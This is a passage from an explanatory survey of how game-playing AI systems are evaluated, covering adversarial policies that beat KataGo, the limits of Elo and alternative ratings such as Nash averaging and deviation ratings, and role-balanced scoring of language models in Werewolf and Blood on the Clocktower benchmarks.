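In small games, where the maximum possible winnings can be computed exactly, the learned adversaries won 86 to 97% of that maximum. In a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, they won 99% of the possible winnings against a player who moved at random, but only 69% against one who called every bet. An older method with built-in poker knowledge won 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. One method can therefore miss about a third of the possible winnings even when the opponent has a very simple weakness, so a tester does better to try several methods and report the highest result.

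A failed attack doesn't prove that a player is hard to beat. Timbers and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play, to play chess and attacked it at several stages of its training. Their adversary beat an early version but none of the later ones. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. The chess program wasn't especially strong, since without search it lost to the lowest setting of the chess engine Stockfish.

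They also point out that exploitability is a crude measure in games like chess. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs to beat the program. By that standard, the strong program would be far better if the clever line is hard to find.

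### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but couldn't see its weights. The researchers measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

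Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

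This second adversary won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, but KataGo shows that a superhuman player can belong to one. An ordinary league would not have revealed this cycle, because nobody who plays Go well in the usual way had tried the adversary's strategy. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team used the strategy without a computer's help and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot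 online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. Against the resulting network, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the other two, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

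| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
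| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Finding the attack took only 6% as much computation as training the defender.

The nine rounds of training gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the defender's training computation. Even with more training, it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the final round did better against deep search, but used 26% of the defender's training computation. A win rate is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable a program is unless the tester also reports how much the defender searched and how much the attacker trained.

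The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network is probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that practises only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its errors. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that nearly every new attack was a variation on the ring, which humans easily recognise. Testers therefore need to train a new adversary for each new version of a program, because reusing a published attack will overrate a program that has trained against it.

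## How are players ranked against each other?

Training a new adversary for every version of a program takes a lot of compute, so most evaluators have the players compete with one another and rank them by the results. The ranking depends on which players take part and what the evaluator counts.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a single number for strength and assumes that the difference between two players' numbers determines who is likely to win. On the scale used in chess, player i beats player j with probability

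P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400)),

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. The Elo system, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, estimates these ratings one game at a time. After each game, player i's rating changes according to the rule

new r_i = old r_i + K × (S − P).

S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. P is the probability that the formula gave before the game, and K is a step size, often 16 or 32. For example, a player rated 1500 has a 36% chance against a player rated 1600. If K is 32, the weaker player gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, after a win and loses about 12 after a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

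This rule gives recent games more weight than old ones, which makes sense for people because their strength changes. This weighting is unnecessary for an AI model that stays the same between games, so evaluators often fit all the results at once, choosing the ratings that make those results most likely. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that when every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings predict each player's total number of wins exactly. Two players with the same total therefore get the same rating, whoever they beat, which causes most of the problems with Elo.

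### When results form a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs and looked closely at three. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was a program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
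|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The value version tends to beat the policy version, the policy version beats Zen, and Zen tends to beat the value version. This kind of cycle is called intransitivity. Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. No other ratings could get all three right, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three choices the same rating and predicts that every match is even.

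To measure how much of a set of results is cyclic, Balduzzi and colleagues convert each win rate p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An even match has log odds of 0, and a 73% chance of winning has log odds of about 1. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, A's log odds against C equal A's against B plus B's against C. The log odds around any loop of three players, from A to B to C and back to A, must then sum to zero.

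Suppose instead that A has log odds of 3 against B, B has 1 against C, and C has 2 against A. These add up to 6 around the loop, so each player has an average cyclic advantage of 2 over the next. Subtracting this leaves 1, −1 and 0, which ratings can reproduce exactly if A and C are equal and B is one unit below them. These remainders are the transitive part of the results, and the advantage of 2 is the cyclic part, which ratings can't describe. Ratings based only on the transitive part would predict that C beats B 73% of the time, but B actually beats C 73% of the time.

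Multidimensional Elo adds a description of the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y, and the log odds of i beating j are

r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

The two extra numbers place each player at a point on a plane. If three players have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle, these numbers give each an advantage over the next one anticlockwise, as in rock-paper-scissors. With them, the method correctly predicts the favourite in all three Go pairings.

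The method predicts results but doesn't rank players. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that it gives each player a list of numbers rather than a single rating.

An apparent cycle can also be due to luck. *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had 20 language models play five board games and found cycles of wins that included up to 19 of the models. But each pair played only one game per tournament, so chance could have produced many of these cycles.

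### Misranking without a cycle

Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows this with a family of three-player examples. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The correct order is A, B, C. But A wins 55% of its games overall and B wins 70%, so Elo puts B first, about 77 points ahead of A, and predicts that A beats B only 39% of the time.

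Bertrand and colleagues address this by giving each player a strength s and a consistency v. The log odds of i beating j are then

v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j).

A player with low consistency gets results close to even against everyone, as A does here. As long as every v is positive, the stronger player is the favourite, so the order by strength is correct. When Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in tables from the spinning-top study, this method predicted the missing results better on average than multidimensional Elo, while using fewer numbers per player. They also applied it to millions of online chess games and StarCraft II tournament games, and found chess closer to fully transitive than StarCraft II.

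### Copies of a weak player

An evaluator can cause the same kind of misranking by accident. Suppose A now beats both B and C 70% of the time, while B still beats C 95% of the time. A wins 70% of its games overall and B wins 62.5%, so Elo correctly puts A first. If the evaluator then adds a second copy of C, A still wins 70%, but B's average rises to 73%. B takes first place, even though no player has changed and A still usually beats B.

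Tournaments of AI systems often include several versions of the same model, which could easily affect the ratings. A developer could also inflate its own model's rating by entering many copies of a weak program that the model beats easily. A rating method is called clone-invariant if adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings.

Copies of a player can distort a rating system's predictions without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the tournament, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. Copies can also affect multidimensional Elo.

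### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a clone-invariant rating called Nash averaging. It treats the table of results as a meta-game in which two managers each secretly enter one player in a match. A manager's payoff is the log odds that their player wins, so whatever one manager gains, the other loses.

The evaluator finds a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a mixture of players that no player can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Each player's rating is its average log odds against this mixture.

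Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The favorite's log odds of winning are 4.6 in every pairing, and the equilibrium gives each player a probability of one third. The table shows the effect of adding a second copy of C.

| Player | Plain average of log odds, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Nash average, two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 0 |
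| Each C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average makes B look best because B now has two easy opponents. In the new equilibrium, the two copies of C split the one-third probability that C had before, so each appears a sixth of the time. B still faces a copy of C a third of the time, so B's rating doesn't change.

In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 70% of the time, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A no matter how many copies of C take part, so A stays first. But B and C are scored only by their results against A. Each beats A 30% of the time, so they tie, even though B beats C 95% of the time. Nash averaging identifies the best players well but can give very little information about the rest. An evaluator who wants a full order can remove the winners and solve the game again, as in the Nash clustering described earlier.

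A tiny change in one result can also shift the ratings a lot. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, both 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three players form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If A wins 50.1% instead, A has a winning record against both other players, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to −1.5. An ordinary tournament has too few games to distinguish these two cases.

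Nash averaging can also rate programs on a set of tasks, with one manager choosing the program and the other choosing the task. Lanctot and colleagues tried this with eight programs and 54 Atari video games. Only four of the games affected the ranking, and an evaluator may reasonably object to a method that ignores the other 50. When they added scores from a human and from a player that moved at random, the ranking again depended on four games, but only one was the same as before.

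### Ratings for more than two players

Outside two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria can give different Nash averages. In 2022, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues avoided this problem by imagining a mediator who recommends a strategy to each player, and choosing the mediator whose recommendations were spread most evenly. This gave unique ratings in games with any number of players, but the ratings weren't clone-invariant, because adding a copy of a strategy changes what counts as evenly spread.

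Deviation ratings, described earlier with the stag hunt, solve this problem with a different choice of mediator. A strategy's deviation gain is what a player would gain by always using it instead of following the mediator. The evaluator chooses the mediator's probabilities to make the largest deviation gain as small as possible. Any strategy whose gain can't be lowered further receives that gain as its rating. The evaluator then holds those ratings fixed and repeats the calculation for the remaining strategies until all of them are rated.

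A copy has no effect because its deviation gain is always the same as the original's. The mediator can divide its recommendations between the two in any proportion without changing anyone else's gain. Marris and colleagues show that deviation ratings equal Nash averages, apart from a constant, in two-player zero-sum games.

One application of the method turns LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, into a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and try to outscore the other, while the third chooses a task and earns more when the gap between the models is larger. Four models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tied for first place, each strong at a different task. The tie is informative if no model is best at everything, but it doesn't help someone choosing one model for a known mix of tasks.

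### Redundant prompts

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two answers. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times, and each one counts towards the Elo-style ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters using 500 prompts and 17 models. They kept adding copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 added prompts, but it stayed first under their own equilibrium ratings even after 500.

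This method is also a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt that separates the two models as much as possible. The rebel gets the lowest possible score if it picks the king's model, so it has to find a different model to challenge it. A model's rating is how much the king would lose by always choosing that model instead of playing the equilibrium strategy. Adding a copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the result.

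But the game has many equilibria, and copies can affect which one the evaluator finds. One of the method's two versions starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes their choices more precise, following the quantal response equilibria described earlier. If the list contains one prompt and nine copies of another, a random choice picks the copied prompt 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similar the prompts are and make copies share the weight of a single prompt, so each of the two prompts starts with a 50% chance. When they left out this step, copies changed the rankings.

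Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so its first place is poor evidence that it was the best model. The comparison between rating methods is still sound because both used the same judgments. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when Liu and colleagues added near-copies.

The choice of rating may also influence what developers build. In a simulation where each new model was designed to maximise its Elo rating, models specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most often. When developers aimed for high equilibrium ratings instead, the models improved across several skills. The simulation is very simple and represents each model as a short list of skill levels, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

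Ignoring repeated prompts isn't always right, however. If thousands of people ask for help with spreadsheets, the repetition shows what users need. Lanctot and colleagues object to this invariance because it prevents evaluators from giving important tasks more weight.

### Ranking by vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking players by election. Each task or game acts as a voter that ranks the players from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Evaluators don't have to compare scores across games, which is difficult when one game is scored in chips and another in seconds. They can also give an important task more votes.

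They compare nine voting rules on three properties. First, if one player beats every other player in a majority of head-to-head comparisons, that player should win. Second, adding near-copies of a player shouldn't change the ranking. Third, if two groups of voters choose the same winner, combining the groups shouldn't change the winner. Only one of the rules, maximal lotteries, has all three properties. It works like Nash averaging, except that the payoff for choosing player i against player j is the number of voters who prefer i minus the number who prefer j.

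Lanctot and colleagues tested whether voting predicts results using 31,049 online games of Diplomacy played by 52,958 people. They ranked the players using most of the games, then checked how well the rankings predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many rivals they beat head-to-head, predicted the order best. It did significantly better than Elo, as did a rule that gives a point for each finish in the top two or three. The Borda count, which gives points for every finishing place, did worse than Elo. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing the rule carefully than for voting in general. The test didn't include maximal lotteries, the rule Lanctot and colleagues prefer.

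Voting also discards information. A program that wins by one point gets the same vote as one that wins by a thousand.

### The case for Elo

Elo remains popular despite these flaws, and its success at predicting games is a good reason. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) studied eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, StarCraft and Chatbot Arena, and statistically rejected the Bradley–Terry model in every one. But when they predicted each game from the games before it, Elo or one of its close relatives did best in seven of the eight.

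This is because a more flexible method has to estimate more numbers. Elo needs one number per player. A method that records a separate win rate for every pair would need about 17 billion numbers for the 185,000 players in the chess data, and most of those pairs never played each other. In the six sets of sports and games where Elo and its relatives clearly did best, players averaged between 39 and 201 games each. With so few games, errors in estimating the extra numbers outweigh the benefit of a more realistic model.

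Tournaments of AI systems usually have few players and many games, so this argument applies less well to them. Two of the eight sets resemble such tournaments. In the card game Hearthstone, with 27 entrants and about 4,600 games each, multidimensional Elo and even the pairwise win rates predicted better than Elo. In Chatbot Arena, with 129 models and about 23,000 comparisons each, all the methods predicted about equally well. Elo therefore seems adequate for predicting a typical comparison on Chatbot Arena, but an evaluator with plenty of data has little reason to rely on it alone.

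A method can predict results well on average and still rank players incorrectly. Tang and colleagues found that methods that predict results well also tend to order pairs of players correctly. But they warn that Elo can produce a wrong overall order if some pairs meet much more often than others, even when the players have a true order with no cycles.

### Games won or opponents beaten

Every ranking also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose one player wins two matches by 70 games to 30 and loses two by 45 to 55. Another wins three by 52 to 48 and loses one by 48 to 52. The first has won 57.5% of its games but only half its matches, while the second has won 51% of its games and three-quarters of its matches. A Bradley–Terry rating ranks the first player higher, while Copeland's rule, which counts opponents beaten, ranks the second higher.

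In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the exploding card loses unless they hold a card that defuses it. Fifty of these programs played a tournament with 500 games per pair, or 612,500 games in total. Twenty-three of the 50 moved by two or more places in the ranking when he counted matches instead of games.

The program with the highest rating won 58.5% of its games but lost to 11 of its 49 opponents, which put it eighth by matches won. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The program that won the most matches won 57% of its games and lost to only two opponents. The rankings by games and by matches still disagreed when the top 20 played again with more games, 2,000 per pair. The program that had led the ratings came second by games won but ninth by matches won,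 losing more matches than it won.

Cycles were also common. Among the top 20 programs in the first tournament, 15% of groups of three beat one another in a circle. Many of these programs were close in strength, so luck may account for some of the cycles. Stronger evidence is that in 26 of the 190 pairs among these programs, the lower-rated program won by a statistically significant margin, when chance alone would explain only about five.

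An evaluator should count games if they expect to face this particular field of opponents and earn something for each game won, but matches if they want a program with few bad match-ups.

Neither count predicted how well the programs would do against outside opponents. Ananda Kumar also had the top 20 play two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The three programs that did best against them, winning about 93% of their games, had ranked 16th, 17th and last among the trained programs by matches won. All three were trained with a method that had them practise often against fixed opponents instead of earlier copies of themselves. Ananda Kumar recommends reporting a rating, a record of matches won and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these supports any claim about the best player.

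## How is skill measured when players have different roles?

The rating methods described so far assume that every player has the same task, or that alternating who moves first cancels any advantage from turn order. In a game like Werewolf, players have different roles, and the rules may make one role much easier than another.

A raw win rate mixes skill with the luck of role assignment. Suppose all the players are equally good and the village wins 73% of games. A model that plays on the village side in 60 of its 100 games will win about 55 on average, while one that plays on that side in 40 will win about 45.

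Playing more games reduces this luck, but it doesn't correct for some roles coming up more often than others. If two of the eight players are werewolves and roles are assigned at random, a model spends three-quarters of its games on the village side. Its win rate then mostly measures village play, so a model that deceives very well but is poor at identifying werewolves looks mediocre.

### Swapping seats and balancing roles

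One remedy, which GENSTRAT also used, is to play each deal twice with the seats swapped. In Game Arena's poker contest, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, trading seats and cards the second time. If the stronger hand wins 30 chips for one model and 24 for the other, the first model finishes 6 chips ahead, and the strength of the hand cancels out. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that some luck remains because the models see the record of earlier hands in each 100-hand session. Once the models have acted differently, the same cards can pose a different problem.

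Seat swapping also works in Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game in which a good team hunts for a demon on the evil team. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that each match consists of two games with the same roles. One model controls the good players and the other controls the evil ones, and they switch sides for the second game. Both games have used the same random seed since April 2026, according to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026). Before then, the two setups weren't always identical.

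Swapping roles takes few games here because one model controls a whole team. When eight different models play Werewolf, there are 840 ways to assign the roles of two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers, so a complete swap would take 840 games. An alternative is to give every model the same number of games in each role. Rotating eight models through eight seats does this in eight games, though each model will have had different teammates.

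Even when models play each role equally often, their overall scores depend on how much weight each role gets. On the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, GPT-5.4 on its low setting won 79% of its games as good and 52% as evil, while DeepSeek V4 Pro won 67% and 63%. If both teams count equally, the two models are almost level, at 65.5% and 65%. If games as good counted for three-quarters of the score, matching the share of villagers in a random Werewolf seating, GPT-5.4 would lead by 72% to 66%.

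### Separate ratings for each role

A tester can avoid choosing weights by rating each role separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does this for a six-player version of Werewolf, giving each model one Elo rating as werewolves and another as villagers. Kimi-K2 rates slightly above Grok-4 as werewolves (1168 to 1134) but far below it as villagers (1091 to 1312).

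The first of these gaps may be luck. Each pair of models played ten games, so each model played about 30 games per role against its six opponents. Chance can easily move a rating based on 30 games by 60 points. The 221-point gap between the two models as villagers is harder to explain by chance.

Separate results for each team can also show a weakness that a single rating hides. On Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 mini on its low setting have almost the same overall rating (1218 and 1213). GPT-5 mini won 22% of its games on each team, while DeepSeek V3.2 won 37% of its games as evil but only 13% as good. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one of the 27 entries that did better as evil.

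### A model of attack, defence and role bias

Separate ratings don't show how much of a werewolf's success comes from the rules. To estimate this, a tester can extend the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that i's werewolves beat j's villagers = a_i − d_j + b.

Here a_i is model i's skill at attack, d_j is model j's skill at defence, and b is the role bias, which is positive if the rules favour the werewolves. The tester chooses the values of a, d and b that make all the observed results most likely.

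Suppose model X has an attack skill of 100 Elo points and a defence skill of 50, model Y has −100 and −50, and the role bias is −100. (One unit of log odds is about 174 Elo points.)

| Werewolves | Villagers | Attack − defence + role bias | Chance that the werewolves win |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 100 − 50 − 100 = −50 | 43% |
| X | Y | 100 + 50 − 100 = +50 | 57% |
| Y | X | −100 − 50 − 100 = −250 | 19% |
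| Y | Y | −100 + 50 − 100 = −150 | 30% |

Adding 100 to both attack skills and changing the role bias to −200 leaves every sum in the table, and so every prediction, the same. In this second description, the rules favour the village heavily rather than somewhat, but both models are better liars, and no number of games can show which description is right.

Testers usually adopt a convention, such as setting the average attack skill and the average defence skill to zero. The role bias is then one side's advantage when average players meet, so it depends on which players are included. In Clocktower Radio's data, the good team won 931 of 1,560 games, or 60%, which is equivalent to an advantage of 68 Elo points. The rules may favour the good team, or these models may be better at reasoning than at deceiving. If newer models were better at deceiving, the advantage would shrink even if the rules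 stayed the same.

For the same reason, a tester can measure whether model X lies better than model Y, but can compare X's skill at lying with its skill at detecting lies only relative to other models. An absolute standard would require knowing the result of perfect play by both sides, called an equilibrium. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider an equilibrium of Werewolf too hard to compute because the players talk in ordinary language.

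The attack–defence model can also explain results that look like cycles. An AI model does better as werewolves than as villagers against the same opponent when its attack is strong and its defence is weak, or when the rules favour the werewolves. Foaster reports this pattern for Grok-4 in some pairings and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, but the pattern can occur without a cycle.

### Game Arena's rules for Werewolf

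Google added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the game as a test of communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, which AI assistants need when they work with people. It has the same number of players, eight, and the same roles as *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier Google test.

The eight players are two werewolves, a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, a Doctor, who protects one player from attack, and four Villagers with no special powers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. In the morning the survivors learn who died and that player's role. They then speak in turn, at most twice each, and vote to exile someone. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

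In early trials the village won too often. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested changes to the rules by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each set. A win rate of 73.4% corresponds to a head start of

400 × log₁₀(0.734 / 0.266) ≈ 176 Elo points.

| Rules | Village win rate | Village's head start in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% | 176 |
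| The Doctor can't protect themselves | 72.4% | 168 |
| In addition, nobody is eliminated after a tied vote, and the speaking and voting order is fixed | 60.6% | 75 |
| In addition, the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running, and the order rotates | 56.7% | 47 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the original imbalance to a simple routine in which the Seer reveals their role at once and the Doctor protects them every night, leaving the werewolves with no good reply. Their figures don't fit this explanation very well. Most of the drop came at the third step, when the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. The last step removed that option but lowered the win rate by only 3.9 points, a difference that chance could explain. The new tie rule may have mattered more, although the speaking order changed at the same step.

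The remaining 47 points also combine role bias with any gap between the model's attack and defence, because the werewolves' log odds of winning are b + a_i − d_i when a model plays itself. A model that is better at lying might make the same rules look balanced. The comparison between rule sets is more reliable, because the same model played under all four.

A comparison can be fair even if the game favours some roles, as long as every model plays every role equally often. Each result is more informative in a balanced game, though, because an expected result reveals little about skill. By a standard statistical measure, a game with a 56.7% favourite provides about a quarter more information about the players' strength than one with a 73.4% favourite.

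### Choosing the role that separates two models

Eight models from early 2026 played 31,472 games under the final rules. To rate them, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate in each role and used the win rates to set the payoffs in a three-player meta-game, adapted from one that Liu and colleagues designed for prompts. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a role. Each of the first two earns its own model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The third earns the absolute difference between the two win rates, so it has an incentive to choose the role where they differ most.

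A small example with two models and two roles shows how this works.

| Model | Win rate as werewolf | Win rate as villager |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 58% |

If the third player chooses the werewolf role, the other two should both choose A. The gap is then zero whichever role the third player picks, so nobody gains by changing alone, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If the third player chooses the villager role, the other two should both choose B, which gives a second Nash equilibrium. The two equilibria rank A and B in opposite orders. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reject Nash equilibria for a related reason. An equilibrium may rest on a single role, in which case luck in that role's results can decide the ranking.

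They use a correlated equilibrium instead. It relies on a mediator like the one described earlier, whose private recommendations no player gains by ignoring. Of the many equilibria of this kind, they take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that it covers as many models and roles as possible. In the example, it has these probabilities:

| Role | Both players choose A | One chooses A, the other B | Both players choose B |
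|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| Villager | 20% | 0% | 36% |

Different models meet only in the werewolf role, where the gap between them is 20 points instead of 8. A model's rating is its average margin when the opponent and role are drawn from these probabilities. A faces B as a werewolf 14% of the time, gaining 20 points, and as a villager 36% of the time, losing 8, so its rating is 0. The same calculation gives B a rating of −4.3.

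The actual method also adjusts for uncertainty, to give less weight to roles with noisy results. It replaces the gap between two win rates with the probability that one model would come out ahead if both rates varied randomly. However, the published formula uses the spread of a single game's result, which doesn't shrink as more games are played. It gives a model that wins 70% of its games only a 56% probability of coming out ahead of one that wins 60%, even after thousands of games have made the order almost certain. The formula therefore shrinks well-measured differences along with doubtful ones, which may be why the ratings below span only seven points.

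### Results by role

| Model | Equilibrium rating, with 95% interval | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 |
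| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

The two Gemini 3 models made positive contributions in all four roles, while GPT-5 mini did badly in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were specifically weak as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggled to share what they had learned without attracting suspicion. That is plausible, but a low win rate doesn't show whether nobody believed the Seer or the werewolves killed it on the first night.

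The equilibrium ratings put the eight models in the same order as Elo, Copeland's rule and Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that accepts head-to-head results one at a time, starting with the largest margin. However, the equilibrium ratings separated second place from third more clearly than Elo, which put those two models only two points apart.

Elo differences are also much smaller in Werewolf than in chess. On the same platform, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is 151 points ahead of GPT-5 mini in Werewolf and 800 points ahead in chess. Each model has at most a few of the eight seats in a Werewolf game, so its teammates determine much of its result. The smaller difference therefore doesn't mean that the models are closer in social skill.

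### Dividing the credit among teammates

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried to measure teamwork by rating the 28 possible pairs of eight models. One pair beat another if both its members won and both of the other pair's members lost. Nearly half of the possible comparisons between pairs never occurred, and the top three pairs tied, so the ranking was not very informative.

They then asked what happens when one model takes another's seat. Let V(C) be the share of games won by a group C of models in the same role, such as the four Villagers. The substitution index is

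S(a, b) = average over groups C containing a of [V(C with b in a's place) − V(C)].

A positive value means the group does better with b. (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write the subtraction in the reverse order but interpret the sign the same way.) If groups with model a win 50% of their games on average and the same groups with b in its place win 56%, the index is 6 percentage points. Only one seat changes at a time, so the index can also show whether a model works well alongside a copy of itself.

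Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 also improved a group unless they replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates. The value of the two Claude models depended on the role and on which model they replaced.

The index is an average, so it may not show that a model works very well with one particular partner. Each group also has little data. Eight models can fill the four Villager seats in 330 ways if the same model can take more than one seat, which leaves an average of about 95 games per group. Averaging over many groups reduces the noise from these small samples.

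Clocktower Radio and Patel's *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026) both avoid the problem by filling each team with copies of one model. The team's result can then be credited entirely to that model, but the test measures only how well it cooperates with itself. A model that will work with other companies' models should be tested in mixed teams.

### Why survival and voting statistics misled

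Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tracked several statistics on things that good players do, such as staying alive and voting for the right people, and found them uninformative or misleading.

Important roles, such as the Seer and the werewolves, survived about half the time for most models. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better, because a survival score penalises players who sacrifice themselves even when that wins the game. For example, a werewolf who lets the village exile them may make a partner look innocent. The harness's instructions also put the team's victory ahead of a model's own survival.

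Voting statistics hardly distinguished the models. Precision at identifying opponents was about 0.65 and the voting success score was close to 1 for all of them. The models usually agreed on a target during the discussion, because a player who voted differently might give away their role or private knowledge. Votes therefore reflected how well a player followed the group rather than what the player had worked out. A player who had correctly identified a werewolf might vote for someone else to stay hidden. The speed and margin of victory also hardly differed between models.

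### Should the most revealing roles count most?

In the example with models A and B, A has the higher equilibrium rating. But if seats are assigned at random, so that each model plays a quarter of its games as a werewolf, A wins 52.5% of its games and B wins 53.5%. B is therefore the better choice for ordinary games of Werewolf, despite its lower rating.

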